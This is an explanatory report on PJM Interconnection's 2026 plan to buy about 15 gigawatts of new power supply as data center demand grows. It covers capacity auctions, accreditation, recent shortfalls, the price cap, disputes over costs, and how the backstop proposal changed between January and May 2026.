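# PJM's 2026 plan to secure 15 gigawatts of new power supply for data centers

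## What is PJM, and how does it secure power supply years ahead?

PJM Interconnection is the largest electric grid operator in the United States. It directs the flow of high-voltage power and runs the wholesale electricity markets for more than 67 million people in all or parts of 13 states and the District of Columbia. Its territory reaches from New Jersey to northern Illinois and south into North Carolina. Data centers are adding demand there faster than developers are adding power plants, so in April 2026 PJM proposed a one-time purchase of new supply, called the backstop procurement, in addition to its regular yearly auction.

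Supply and demand on a grid must match at every moment. PJM's operators forecast demand, tell power plants when to run, and react within seconds when a line fails or a plant shuts down unexpectedly. PJM itself owns no plants or power lines, has no shareholders and serves no households (PJM, 2024). At the end of 2025 it counted 1,116 member companies, 88,417 miles of transmission lines and 185,989 megawatts of generating capacity. (A megawatt will supply several hundred homes; a thousand megawatts make a gigawatt, about the output of one large nuclear reactor.) Because it owns no plants, PJM cannot build one when it expects a shortage. It can only pay other companies to build one, or write market rules that make building worthwhile.

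### Capacity and energy

Power plants in the region sell two main products. Energy is the electricity itself, which buyers pay for by the megawatt-hour, a day ahead or in real time. Capacity is the ability to supply power when the grid needs it most, and it is priced separately, in dollars per megawatt-day. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which must approve PJM's market rules, explains in *Understanding Wholesale Capacity Markets* that capacity sellers earn money for committing to be available, whether or not they generate electricity.

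A small gas plant that can be relied on for 100 megawatts might run for only 50 hours a year, on the hottest afternoons and the coldest mornings. Selling the 5,000 megawatt-hours it generates at $200 each would bring in $1 million, before fuel costs. At a capacity price of $325 per megawatt-day, the same plant would earn 100 × $325 × 365, or about $11.9 million, for being available all year.

Without that second income, the owner would probably close the plant, and the grid would lack it on the few days it is needed. Economists call the gap between what such plants earn from energy and what they cost to keep open "missing money". Capacity markets are one way to close this gap. According to *PJM's Electric Capacity Market* (2025), a report by the US Congressional Research Service, most of Texas has no capacity market and relies on high energy prices to attract investment, while in many other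 states regulators plan supply with utilities that own both plants and wires.

### Accredited capacity

No plant is certain to deliver its full output when the grid needs it most. Turbines break down, gas supplies fail in the cold, and the sun sets before the winter evening peak. PJM therefore multiplies each plant's maximum output by the percentage it can count on when the risk of a power shortage is greatest. The result is the plant's accredited capacity, which PJM calls unforced capacity, or UCAP.

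A modern gas plant of the combined-cycle type, with a maximum output of 1,000 megawatts, makes a convenient example. PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2028/2029 Base Residual Auction* put this type at 78%, so the calculation is:

1,000 MW × 0.78 = 780 MW of accredited capacity

The owner can sell 780 megawatts in the capacity market, worth about $92.5 million a year at $325 per megawatt-day. A nuclear plant of the same size would count as 960 megawatts, a battery that can discharge for four hours as 590, and a solar farm with sun-tracking panels as 100.

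To set the percentages, PJM analyzes weather going back to 1993 and how each type of plant would have performed in it, including the risk that many plants fail together. A winter storm in December 2022 made that risk clear when it knocked out gas plants across the region. PJM first used this method in its July 2024 auction. The market monitor, an independent body that watches PJM's markets for flaws and abuse, objected that PJM had introduced the method before fully testing it.

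The ratings change every year. In PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction*, the combined-cycle rating is 75%, so the plant in the example loses 30 accredited megawatts even though the plant itself hasn't changed. The region's total accredited supply can also rise or fall this way without anyone building or closing a plant, so a gain or shortage that PJM reports in accredited megawatts may partly reflect new ratings.

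### The reliability requirement

PJM plans for enough capacity that it expects supply to fall short on no more than about one day in ten years. This amount of capacity is the reliability requirement, and PJM recalculates it for every delivery year, the period from June 1 to May 31 for which it buys capacity.

The calculation starts from a forecast of peak demand. In PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) the forecast peak is 165,954 megawatts. PJM's studies call for a reserve margin of 20% above that, which comes to roughly 199,000 megawatts of installed plant. PJM then converts installed megawatts into accredited ones with an average rating for the whole fleet, about 78%:

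1.20 × 0.7834 = 0.9401

165,954 MW × 0.9401 = 156,013 MW

The requirement is smaller than the peak it has to cover because it is measured in accredited megawatts, which are discounted from maximum output. The 156,013 accredited megawatts represent a fleet whose combined maximum output is well above the peak.

For 2028/2029, PJM has secured 6,831 megawatts less than the requirement, which leaves an installed reserve of 14.7% instead of 20%. PJM cautions in its *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) that such a shortage does not necessarily mean it will be unable to serve customers, but that it would have to run the system with thinner reserves and at greater risk. The standard of one day in ten years is an average over many possible combinations of weather, demand and breakdowns, and a thin reserve is enough in a mild year with few breakdowns. A shortfall increases the number of combinations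 in which supply runs out. A long cold spell with widespread plant failures is among the more dangerous of these.

Any error in the demand forecast also causes an error in the requirement. The requirement will be too high if data centers arrive late or never, and too low if they arrive early. PJM gets much of its information about data centers from electric distributors, the local utilities that own the wires to customers and report expected demand to PJM.

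### How the yearly auction works

PJM buys most of the region's capacity in one main auction a year, the Base Residual Auction. It normally holds the auction about three years before the delivery year so that winning developers have time to build. The schedule slipped when FERC ordered a delay in response to a 2016 complaint and PJM later asked for more time to redesign its rules. PJM has been running auctions in quick succession since then to catch up. The July 2026 auction took place about 23 months before its delivery year, which leaves little time to build a large power plant.

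PJM first draws a demand curve on behalf of all buyers. The curve sets the price PJM will pay for each quantity of capacity. It slopes downward around the reliability requirement, so the price rises as capacity becomes scarcer. Under the normal rules, the curve's height depends on the cost of building a new plant, minus part of the plant's expected earnings from selling energy.

Plant owners then submit offers, each with a quantity and a minimum price. Companies that can pay customers to cut their use in an emergency may also submit offers, because cutting demand by a megawatt helps the grid as much as generating one. Most existing plants have to take part, so that a large owner can't hold one plant back to raise the price and profit on its others. PJM also tests whether the market would have enough supply without its three largest suppliers. In July 2026 it would not, so PJM limited the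 prices that existing plants could offer.

Next, PJM accepts offers from the cheapest upward until supply meets the demand curve. The price at that point is the clearing price, and every successful seller receives it. To simplify, suppose PJM needs 120 megawatts regardless of price, and three 40-megawatt plants ask for $50, $120 and $300 per megawatt-day. PJM needs all three, so each owner receives $300, including the one that asked for $50. If PJM needed only 80 megawatts, the price would be $120. An area may have a higher clearing price if power lines cannot carry enough electricity into it.

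Auctions since the one for 2026/2027 have also had a price cap and a price floor. If the cap in the example were $200, the $300 plant would drop out, the price would stop at $200 and PJM would be 40 megawatts short. The actual cap for 2028/2029 was $325 per megawatt-day and the floor was $175. Both change slightly each year because PJM fixes them per megawatt of installed capacity and then divides by the accreditation rating of a reference plant. In PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026), that rating falls from 79% to 76%, which raises the cap to $337.83.

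The cap protects customers from very high prices but may discourage the investment that would bring prices down. PJM acknowledges that a cap below its normal demand curve can reduce supply. Its chief operating officer, Stu Bressler, defended the cap by arguing that investors might not be able to build soon enough to take advantage of a higher price, as *Power* magazine reported in *PJM's 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*. That is a fair point on a 23-month schedule, but it would be weaker if PJM returned to a three-year schedule.

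Load-serving entities, the companies that supply electricity to end customers, pay for the capacity. One whose customers need 1,000 accredited megawatts pays $325,000 a day at a price of $325 per megawatt-day, or about $119 million a year, and passes the cost on in its rates. Companies with their own plants or long-term contracts are largely shielded from the auction price. For everyone else, the auction doesn't assign the cost of new demand to whoever caused it, so when a data center's demand pushes up the price, households pay more too.

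### Utilities that supply their own capacity

Some utilities stay out of the auction. Under an option called the Fixed Resource Requirement, a utility shows PJM that it has enough capacity of its own to cover its customers' needs, including reserves. PJM subtracts those needs from the amount it has to buy at auction, but still counts the capacity toward the region's total. For 2028/2029, these utilities committed 10,864 megawatts, about 7% of the capacity PJM secured.

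The share can change substantially when a large utility switches. The Dominion zone, which covers parts of Virginia and North Carolina and has a large number of data centers, supplied itself for several years and returned to the auction for 2025/2026. Utilities that use the option are exempt from the backstop procurement and its costs.

### Who decides what

PJM has an independent board, whose members may not work for a PJM member company, that decides which proposals to send to FERC. PJM's member companies, including plant owners, utilities and power traders, debate and vote on proposals first, but the effect of their vote depends on which document PJM wants to change. PJM's *Federal Power Act Sections 205 and 206* explains this division of authority. Changes to the Operating Agreement, which governs PJM as an organization, normally need the members' approval. PJM can file changes to most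 of the tariff, which contains the auction rules, without their approval, so their vote on those changes is advisory.

FERC approves or rejects the rules but does not run the auction or pick the price. Its authority covers wholesale sales and interstate transmission. States largely control retail rates, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Legal Framework of the Federal Power Act* (2020). They also largely decide where plants may go and, in many cases, what utilities must buy. State commissions can therefore do much to help or hinder a new plant, and they oversee how capacity costs are passed on to households. Unlike PJM, however, they have no right to file changes to PJM's rules. Their joint organization, OPSI (2026), has asked FERC for that right. FERC took up the question at a July 2026 conference on PJM's governance. Utility Dive reported that participants also discussed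 a more independent board and wider filing rights for PJM.

The market monitor, a company called Monitoring Analytics, has influence but no vote. It reviews sellers' conduct, can trigger a federal investigation, and freely publishes criticism of PJM. In December 2024, PJM asked FERC for several changes to the auction that largely followed the monitor's recommendations.

### Two legal routes for changing the rules

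The Federal Power Act, which gives FERC its authority, governs changes to PJM's market rules. Under section 205, PJM proposes a change and FERC decides whether it is "just and reasonable". PJM does not have to prove that the old rule was bad or that its proposal is the best available. The U.S. Code (2011) requires sixty days' notice unless FERC allows less, and lets FERC suspend a change for up to five months while it reviews it further.

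Section 206 is for challenging a rule already in force. A state, a company or a consumer advocate can file a complaint, and FERC can also act on its own initiative. This route is harder because FERC must find the existing rule unjust or unreasonable before it can set a replacement. PJM's board must also use section 206 to change the Operating Agreement against the members' will.

A complaint can lead PJM to file a change itself, as happened with the price cap. In December 2024, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, filed a complaint asking FERC to force PJM to lower the maximum auction price, and four other governors supported him. PJM and Pennsylvania settled, PJM proposed the cap and floor itself, and FERC approved them in April 2025. PJM also used section 205 for the backstop procurement, which it filed on July 31, 2026, and which FERC has since suspended.

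## Why is PJM running short of capacity?

Until recently, PJM had a surplus of cheap capacity. The auction for 2024/2025 secured a reserve of 20.4%, above the target of 17.7%, at a price of $28.92 per megawatt-day. The next auction, in July 2024, ended at more than nine times that price, and the three auctions since have all ended at the price cap.

### The last four auctions

The results below come mainly from PJM's report on the July 2026 auction and two earlier reports, the *2026/2027 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) and the *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025). Capacity is in accredited megawatts, and the comparison with the requirement includes utilities that supply their own capacity.

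| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Total cost | Capacity secured against the requirement | New plants and upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/2026 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | Above it (18.5% reserve, 17.8% target) | – |
| 2026/2027 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 146,244 of 146,105 MW (139 above) | Nearly 2,700 MW |
| 2027/2028 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 145,777 of 152,400 MW (6,623 below) | 774 MW |
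| 2028/2029 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 149,182 of 156,013 MW (6,831 below) | 525 MW |

The total cost is the capacity bought at auction multiplied by the price, not what customers actually pay.

The 2027/2028 auction was the first to miss the requirement since the auctions began in 2007. PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026) puts the shortage at 6,517 megawatts, after also counting customers who have committed to use less power when prices are high.

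Some accounts, including one in Carrier Management (2026), count three misses in a row instead of two. The market monitor counts only the auction itself, which fell 208.7 megawatts short for 2026/2027. PJM adds a surplus of 347.7 megawatts from utilities outside the auction, which puts supply 139 megawatts above the requirement, as Energy Central's *PJM's Latest Capacity Auction* explains. By either count, supply nearly equaled the requirement that year, and a gap of more than 6 gigawatts then opened in a single auction.

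### Data center demand

Data centers caused most of that sudden change. PJM's forecast of peak demand rose by 5,250 megawatts, to 164,579, between the auctions for 2026/2027 and 2027/2028, according to Langbein's *27/28 BRA Results* (2025), a PJM presentation. Data centers accounted for nearly 5,100 of those megawatts, the Southern Maryland Chronicle reported in *PJM Capacity Auction Signals Higher Electricity Costs in 2026* (2025). Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor, reports a similar increase in its *Market Monitor Report* (2026), where the data center demand included in the forecast rises by 5,078 megawatts, from 11,993 to 17,071.

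The reliability requirement rose even more than the forecast, by 6,295 megawatts. The factor by which PJM multiplies the forecast peak went from 0.917 to 0.926, largely because PJM raised the target reserve from 19.1% to 20%:

5,250 MW × 0.917 = 4,814 MW from higher demand

164,579 MW × 0.009 = 1,481 MW from the higher factor

Supply also fell by 467 megawatts. Together, these changes turned a surplus of 139 megawatts into a shortage of 6,623 megawatts. Data centers added about 4,700 megawatts to the requirement, or roughly 70% of the change from surplus to shortage.

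Most of the data center demand in the forecast did not yet exist. The monitor classed 13,018 of the 17,071 megawatts as additions to existing demand. Without them, the requirement would have been about 12,000 megawatts lower, and the same supply would have exceeded it by more than 5,000 megawatts. The shortage therefore depends heavily on how many of these data center projects are built. Charles River Associates' *Grid Under Pressure* points out that PJM has since lowered its demand forecast for 2027/2028. The shortage in that year may be smaller than the auction suggested.

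The shortage hardly changed in the next auction because the requirement rose by 3,613 megawatts and supply by 3,404. Higher average accreditation accounted for about 2,340 megawatts of the increase in the requirement and much of the increase in supply. Forecast demand grew by only 1,374.5 megawatts, mostly from large loads.

### Retired plants and new ratings

PJM had little surplus left when the data centers arrived. Between 2011 and 2023, owners closed about 54 gigawatts of plants, many of them old coal plants. That is roughly as much as New York's entire grid. Developers replaced them with efficient gas plants while demand barely grew, so the closures caused no shortage at the time. Auction prices fell from $140 per megawatt-day for 2021/2022 to $28.92 for 2024/2025, which gave owners of aging plants little reason to keep them open.

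Closures are still reducing supply. Coal plants offered 3,541 fewer megawatts in the July 2026 auction than in the one before, mainly because of planned retirements. Gas plants offered 5,550 more, but little of that came from new plants. PJM attributes the increase largely to higher accreditation ratings, plants that had switched to gas, and plants that PJM had previously excused from the auction.

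Accreditation had the opposite effect in the July 2024 auction, when PJM first used its current method. PJM estimates that the change and related rules reduced accredited supply by about 2,600 megawatts. It argues that the old method had overstated what plants could deliver in an emergency. The 2,600 megawatts can't simply be subtracted from the later shortages, because the ratings also affect how much capacity PJM requires. But the new ratings did make supply look tighter in that auction, which was also when the price first jumped.

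The monitor and PJM disagreed about how much the new method had contributed to that jump. Responding to the monitor's analysis, PJM (2024) argued that changes the monitor itself had recommended would have pushed the price even higher, to the maximum across the whole region.

### Why high prices have brought few new plants

Only 524.7 megawatts of new generation and upgrades cleared in the July 2026 auction, although high capacity prices are supposed to attract new supply. That was about 0.4% of the capacity PJM bought there, with 317.1 megawatts from new generation and 207.6 from upgrades to existing or planned plants. The auction for 2026/2027 brought in more, nearly 2,700 megawatts, but this was still far less than that year's growth in forecast demand, which PJM put at more than 5,400 megawatts.

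One cause is the backlog of plants waiting for permission to connect to the grid. PJM studies each project's effect on the network before the project can connect, and for years it processed applications one by one. A plant due to open by June 2027 probably applied between 2015 and 2021, before the rise in prices and data center demand. PJM now studies projects in groups, gives priority to those most ready to build, and expects to process new applications in one to two years.

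PJM argues that the main obstacles to new supply now lie outside its connection studies. Projects totaling about 57 gigawatts of maximum output have finished those studies and signed or received connection agreements, but many have not been built. Since 2020, developers have canceled agreements for about 24 gigawatts, including 13.5 gigawatts of gas plants. PJM points to local opposition, permits, and waits for gas turbines and large transformers, which have grown from 18 months to between three and four years.

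PJM runs the connection process, so it has an interest in blaming other obstacles, but Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) also identified permits, siting and equipment as major barriers in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*. They were writing for New Jersey's utility regulator, and their finding does not obviously favor the state, since permits are largely a state and local responsibility. The old backlog still contributes to the current shortage because it delayed plants that might otherwise be running by now.

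The delayed auctions made it even harder to add supply quickly. PJM estimates that developing the gas plant it uses as a reference now takes 44 months, up from 24, while a gigawatt of new data center demand can appear in 12 to 18 months. A developer who began work on such a plant when the price jumped in July 2024 would finish around March 2028, just before the 2028/2029 delivery year. The latest auction was held 23 months before its delivery year, far too late for a developer to start a plant then and finish in time. Even the normal three years would be too short unless the developer had begun work before the auction.

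Developers also have to consider how long high prices will last. PJM's auction sets a price for one year, while a large gas plant can cost $2.5 billion and earn money over decades. If data center demand fails to appear, or PJM changes the rules, the price could collapse soon after the plant opens. Lahvis and colleagues conclude that one-year prices alone will not attract the necessary investment. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* that Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy drew a similar lesson from the July 2026 auction result, warning of "an intervention doom loop".

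### How much the price cap matters

PJM and Pennsylvania originally agreed on the cap and floor only for the 2026/2027 and 2027/2028 auctions. In April 2026, FERC extended them to the next two auctions, according to Clean Power Press (2026).

The cap directly excluded little supply. In the auction for 2027/2028, sellers asked more than the cap for 809.6 megawatts, so PJM did not buy them. Buying them all would still have left a shortage of about 5,800 megawatts. For 2028/2029, PJM reran the auction without the cap or floor:

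| 2028/2029 auction | Actual result | Simulation without cap and floor |
|---|---|---|
| Price in most of the region | $325.00 | $554.72 |
| Capacity bought at auction | 138,317.8 MW | 138,394.6 MW |
| Total cost | $16.4 billion | $29.7 billion |

Removing the limits would have added $13.3 billion to the total and only 77 megawatts of supply. Almost all of the extra money would have gone to sellers whose capacity PJM was buying anyway.

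PJM's simulation used the offers that sellers had submitted under the cap, and PJM does not know what they would have offered without it. A higher price might have persuaded some owners to delay a closure, or some developers to start building. PJM also argues that the cap encourages plants to sell their capacity to neighboring regions where prices are higher. The July 2026 report lists 2,334 megawatts of installed capacity as exported or removed from PJM's market, which would not have closed the gap even if all of it had returned.

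Monitoring Analytics estimates in its *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) that the cap saved customers $3.2 billion for 2026/2027 and $9.9 billion for 2027/2028. The cap's long-term effect on investment is harder to judge, but the shortage would have appeared in both recent auctions even without the cap.

### What data centers have added to capacity costs

The monitor estimates that data centers added $29.4 billion to the cost of the last four auctions, or 46% of the $63.6 billion total. The monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that data centers accounted for $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the cost of the 2028/2029 auction. Without them, that auction would have cost about $10.1 billion, so they raised its cost by roughly 62%.

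The monitor reaches these figures by removing existing and forecast data centers from the demand forecast, calculating what the auction would then have cost, and attributing the difference from the actual cost to data centers.

The simplified auction with three 40-megawatt plants shows why the difference can be so large. With 80 megawatts of demand, PJM would buy the capacity offered at $50 and $120 per megawatt and pay both plants $120, for a total of $9,600 a day. If a 40-megawatt data center were added, PJM would also need the $300 plant and would pay all three plants $300, for a total of $36,000 a day. Of the $26,400 increase, $12,000 would be for the data center's own capacity and $14,400 would come from the higher price of the other 80 megawatts.

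The monitor's estimate has fallen with each auction, from $9.3 billion for 2025/2026 to $7.3 billion, $6.5 billion and then $6.3 billion, even though data center demand in the forecast more than doubled over the first three auctions. The price cap helps explain this, because once the price reaches the cap, more demand worsens the shortage but can't raise the price.

The monitor also repeated the calculation, removing only the data centers that did not yet exist. The result was $6.2 billion for 2027/2028 and $21.3 billion for the first three auctions, according to Energy Central's *Data centers were 40% of PJM capacity costs in last auction*. The full estimate for those three auctions is $23.1 billion, so expected data centers account for most of it. Customers must pay these higher prices whether or not the projects are finished.

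The consultancy E3 gives data centers a smaller share of the blame. Its *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) attributes about half of the price increase between the auctions for 2024/2025 and 2025/2026 to growing demand, mainly from data centers, and the rest to changes such as plant retirements and new market rules. For the 2025/2026 auction, the monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total, or about 63%, to data centers.

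The two percentages differ partly because E3 divided an increase among several causes, while the monitor estimated what would have happened without one of them. When supply is tight, removing any one cause may be enough to lower the price. For example, if a plant closes and a data center of the same size opens, undoing either change might restore the surplus. Each change could then account for most of the price increase, and the shares would add up to more than 100%. The monitor's figure is a reasonable estimate of what customers would have saved without data centers, but it does not show that the other causes were minor.

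The comparison also becomes less certain over longer periods, because without data centers, lower prices might have led more owners to close their plants. According to RTO Insider, the monitor accepts that supply would eventually have tightened anyway, but more slowly, giving the market more time to respond.

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros of SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the data center industry, put more of the blame on PJM. In *Full of Cold Air* (2026), they reconstructed the model PJM uses to set its reserve target and estimated that errors in the model had cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. The monitor's basic point could hold even if these errors raised costs, because a flawed requirement also costs more to meet when demand is higher.

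The monitor wants PJM to keep data centers out of the main auction and buy capacity for them separately. In November 2026, the monitor and state ratepayer advocates urged PJM to postpone the auction planned for December until PJM removed data centers from the forecast (Howland, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*, 2026). They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

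## Who asked for an emergency purchase, and what did PJM propose in April 2026?

In January 2026, the White House and the governors of all 13 PJM states asked PJM to buy extra capacity that year. PJM already had a rule for such purchases, but it could use the rule only after three auctions in a row had fallen short, and by PJM's count only one had by then.

### The three-auction rule

Under the rule, which is part of PJM's tariff, three auctions in a row that fall short allow PJM to ask FERC to approve a purchase, according to *US Data Center Demand* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins. They do not start a purchase automatically.

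Waiting makes some sense, because a single shortage may come from a forecast that proves too high, or higher prices may attract enough supply to end it by the next auction. But the third auction that could fall short was planned for December 2026, and PJM would then have had to file with FERC, which normally takes at least 60 days. A purchase could hardly have begun before early 2027, only months before the first delivery year with a shortage starts in June.

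FERC raised the subject before the White House did. On December 18, 2025, in an order about data centers beside power plants, it directed PJM to report on several proposals for adding supply faster. One was a change to the backstop rule that would help PJM respond to "acute resource adequacy shortfalls". FERC also asked for a schedule and asked whether any of the proposals could be in place by the next auction, but it did not order PJM to buy anything.

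PJM replied on January 20 in its *Informational Report* (2026) that it intended to use the backstop as soon as practical but might have to change the tariff first. By then the White House and the governors had published their own request.

### The Statement of Principles

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum and Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who lead the White House National Energy Dominance Council, signed the Statement of Principles Regarding PJM with the 13 governors on January 15. They presented it the next day at a White House event. PJM had no representative there, Utility Dive reported. PJM's board published its own decision a few hours later.

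The two documents addressed many of the same issues. The table draws on Latham & Watkins' comparison, the list of principles in the National Governors Association's *Governors Collaborate to Ensure Regional Energy Affordability*, and PJM's *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026).

| Subject | What the White House and governors asked for | What PJM's board decided |
|---|---|---|
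| New supply | A backstop auction by September 2026, with 15 years of price certainty for new plants | Start designing a backstop procurement immediately; no purchase date or contract length |
| Who pays | Load-serving entities with new data centers that have neither secured new supply nor agreed to cut their use in a shortage | Consider charging load-serving entities whose growing demand leaves them short |
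| Price cap and floor | Extend both to the next two auctions | Ask for comments by January 30 |
| Demand forecasts | Count only new large loads with a firm contract, collateral or a similar financial commitment | Apply a similar test to near-term projects, let states review them, and remove duplicates |
| Connecting new plants | Complete studies within 150 days and give priority to plants chosen in the backstop auction | Open a separate ten-month track for up to ten projects a year |
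| Capacity market | Reform it in time for the auction planned for May 2027 | Review its incentives for investment in the first half of 2026 |

The 15 years of price certainty were meant to encourage developers who were reluctant to build based on one-year prices. The Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Calls for Emergency Power Auction to Build Big Power Plants* (2026) valued the new plants at more than $15 billion, which would pay for about six large gas plants at $2.5 billion each. The department also accused PJM of forcing nearly 17 gigawatts of reliable plants offline, although owners, not PJM, generally decide whether to close a plant.

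PJM can charge load-serving entities but not individual data centers, so the principle on costs had two steps. In the first, PJM would charge the load-serving entities whose new data centers lacked their own supply. It would divide any remaining cost among load-serving entities according to how far their customers' needs exceeded the capacity they had already secured. For the second step, the governors promised to have state regulators create rates that would pass the cost of the new supply on to the data centers responsible.

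The Statement is not binding, and keeping that promise would take separate action in each state. On May 5, PJM's chief executive, David Mills, wrote to remind the governors of the promise and warned that other customers might end up paying without new state rules (PJM, 2026). Some states had already changed governors since the signing. Glenn Youngkin had signed for Virginia, for example, but Mills addressed the reminder to Youngkin's successor, Abigail Spanberger.

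### The board's decision of January 16

When the Statement appeared, PJM's board was finishing its own process for deciding how to connect large loads, which it defined as additions of at least 50 megawatts at one site. PJM's members had debated the question since the previous year but had not reached consensus on any of 12 proposals (PJM, 2026), so the board combined parts of several.

The board agreed that PJM should not wait for two more auctions to fall short. It saw the 2027/2028 result as a clear sign that PJM had to act, and cited FERC's questions about the backstop as another reason to move quickly. It also doubted that one-year prices alone could get enough plants built. Utility Dive reported that only 2.1 gigawatts of new generation had started operating in 2025 by early October, compared with 4.8 gigawatts in all of 2024.

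According to Latham & Watkins, the signatories wanted PJM to file new rules quickly and thought further consultation was unnecessary. But the board thought the existing backstop rules were not detailed enough to use, and wanted members to discuss the design first. It recommended looking more closely at a proposal from the power companies Constellation and Talen, the demand-response company CPower, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

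The board also did not want PJM to become the region's long-term buyer of capacity. In the yearly auction, a plant's owner bears the risk of a bad investment. Under a 15-year commitment, customers could keep paying for a plant for years even if the demand that justified it never appeared. The board therefore described the backstop as a transitional measure, for use while PJM reviewed its markets.

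Two other decisions gave data centers a reason to find their own supply. Large loads that brought their own new capacity could use the faster connection track for the plants they sponsored. Under a policy called connect and manage, those that did not could still connect, but PJM would have their power use cut before turning to its regular emergency measures.

Mills discussed the plans with PJM's members for two hours on January 22, starting with whether a September auction was feasible, the American Public Power Association reported. To buy anything in 2026, PJM would have to file its new rules with FERC by the summer.

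### A two-stage alternative in February

PJM's first design differed considerably from its April proposal. In its *Reliability Backstop Design Working Paper*, dated February 18, 2026, PJM suggested splitting the purchase into two stages based on how soon projects could be ready.

The first stage would be for projects that could start construction soon, such as those with a secured site and a signed connection agreement. PJM would collect and evaluate offers in four to six months, and the plants would have to be running by the 2030/2031 delivery year. The second stage would take nine to twelve months or longer. It would be open to projects that had not yet applied to connect, with start dates up to 2032/2033 or possibly later. PJM could run the stages at the same time or one after the other.

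This arrangement would have let PJM commit to the quickest projects without waiting for developers who still needed sites and studies. But projects in the later stage would have depended on longer-range demand forecasts, which are where PJM is least certain how many data centers there will be.

PJM had already considered helping buyers and sellers find each other, but it expected to have to act as the buyer itself. It was unclear who would sign private contracts on behalf of new demand, and whether those buyers would be creditworthy. PJM also planned to leave out companies that pay customers to use less electricity, because the White House and governors had asked for new generation. In April, it reversed that position, dropped the two stages, and put private contracts first.

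### The proposal of April 10

On April 8, PJM's board opened a fast-track consultation on the backstop, with a members' vote planned for May 27 and a FERC filing for early June (PJM, 2026). Two days later, PJM published the proposal, *Reliability Backstop Procurement*. PJM based the initial target of about 15 gigawatts (14.9 before rounding) on the growth it expected in large loads by the summer of 2029.

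PJM planned to meet the target in two successive steps:

1. **Matchmaking process, September 2026 to March 2027.** PJM and the consultancy Charles River Associates would introduce large loads to developers of new supply. The two sides would then negotiate private contracts without PJM taking part.
2. **Central procurement, from March 2027.** PJM would ask for offers and buy the capacity that was still missing.

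If private contracts had covered 6 of the 15 gigawatts, PJM would have tried to buy the other 9. The electric distributors could also have changed the target before the purchase, for instance if a data center had canceled its project or agreed to use less power during a shortage.

PJM put private contracts first because suppliers and large power users had told it that they could divide risks and costs more efficiently that way. A data center company and a developer can agree on a price, location and starting date that suit them, while PJM has to use standard terms. PJM had no direct experience with such contracts. It had chosen the six-month period on advice and asked its members whether that was long enough.

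In the central procurement, sellers could offer capacity for any period from 2 to 15 years. A developer who needed a loan for a gas plant would probably want a term close to 15 years, while a company that pays customers to cut their electricity use might accept a few years. PJM would pay each successful seller through a contract for differences, which tops up the seller's auction revenue to the agreed price or takes back any excess.

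All the new supply and any grid upgrades it needed had to be in service by June 1, 2031. If a new gas plant took 44 months, a developer starting from scratch would have had to begin by October 2027, about seven months after the start of the central procurement in March. PJM needed part of that time to choose the winners.

The selected projects would also have had to go through PJM's ordinary connection studies. The White House and the governors had asked PJM to give them priority, but PJM decided not to create a special track for them. Developers without study results would have had to estimate the cost of grid upgrades themselves and pay the difference if their estimates were too low.

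#### Which resources counted as new

PJM wanted to pay only for capacity that the region would not otherwise have, so a new resource had to add both generating capacity and rights to deliver it to the grid. PJM also excluded any resource whose capacity it had already bought for a future year. By March 2027, this exclusion would have covered every delivery year up to 2029/2030.

New plants, additions to existing plants, and already closed plants that their owners rebuilt or brought back into service all qualified. Requiring that plants be closed already kept owners from shutting a working plant to reopen it under a better contract. Companies that cut customers' electricity use in a shortage and small local generators and batteries could also take part if they could name the sites and show contracts for the full term of their offer.

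Keeping an old plant open, renewing its license or switching it to another fuel did not count. This prevented owners from collecting a long-term payment for plants they might have kept running anyway. But PJM also could not use the backstop to delay a closure, even though 500 megawatts from an old coal plant would help in a shortage as much as 500 from a new gas plant with the same accreditation. The coal plant's owner would have had to rely on the regular auction price.

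### Why some accounts call it an emergency purchase

On the day PJM published the plan, Bloomberg Law's *PJM Targets 15 Gigawatts of New Power for Data Center Boom* (2026) called it "an emergency proposal". The Department of Energy had already called for an "emergency procurement auction" in January. PJM itself described the plan in April as a "one-time, transitional procurement".

Grid operators normally use "emergency" for shortages that last hours or days, so the word can be misleading here. The backstop could not help in such a shortage until the new plants were running, which might have taken until 2031 under the April plan.

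PJM called the purchase one-time, meaning that it would return to relying on competitive markets as soon as possible afterward. That may be difficult, because PJM projected a shortage of 50 to 60 gigawatts within a decade, and the full 15 gigawatts would have covered only 25% to 30% of it. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies had predicted in January that the purchase would "snowball into more", Utility Dive reported. When PJM revised the proposal in May, it kept "one-time" but dropped "transitional".

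### Why PJM moved its own purchase to September

The April timetable did not give the White House and the governors what they had asked for. Matchmaking would begin in September 2026, but PJM itself would not buy anything until March 2027. That was about when the old three-auction rule could have allowed a purchase, if the next two auctions had also fallen short. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, said in April that she was "perplexed" by the March date, according to Utility Dive.

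On May 19, the board announced that PJM would start its own purchase in September, while matchmaking was still under way. Board chair Paula Conboy wrote that waiting until 2027 "presents a heightened reliability risk", as Acharya (2026) reported in *PJM moves up 'backstop' reliability auction to September*. The board believed that demand from large loads was growing too quickly and that an earlier purchase would still leave room for private contracts to supply later years.

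The board had another reason not to make its purchase depend on the private contracts. A data center that secures new supply can avoid the risk of being cut off first under connect and manage, so the value of a contract depends partly on those rules. The board thought possible appeals and lawsuits might keep the rules from being final until sometime in 2027. Some buyers might have waited until then to sign, so six months of matchmaking might have produced few contracts. Buying in September would also let PJM and its members work on broader market reforms sooner.

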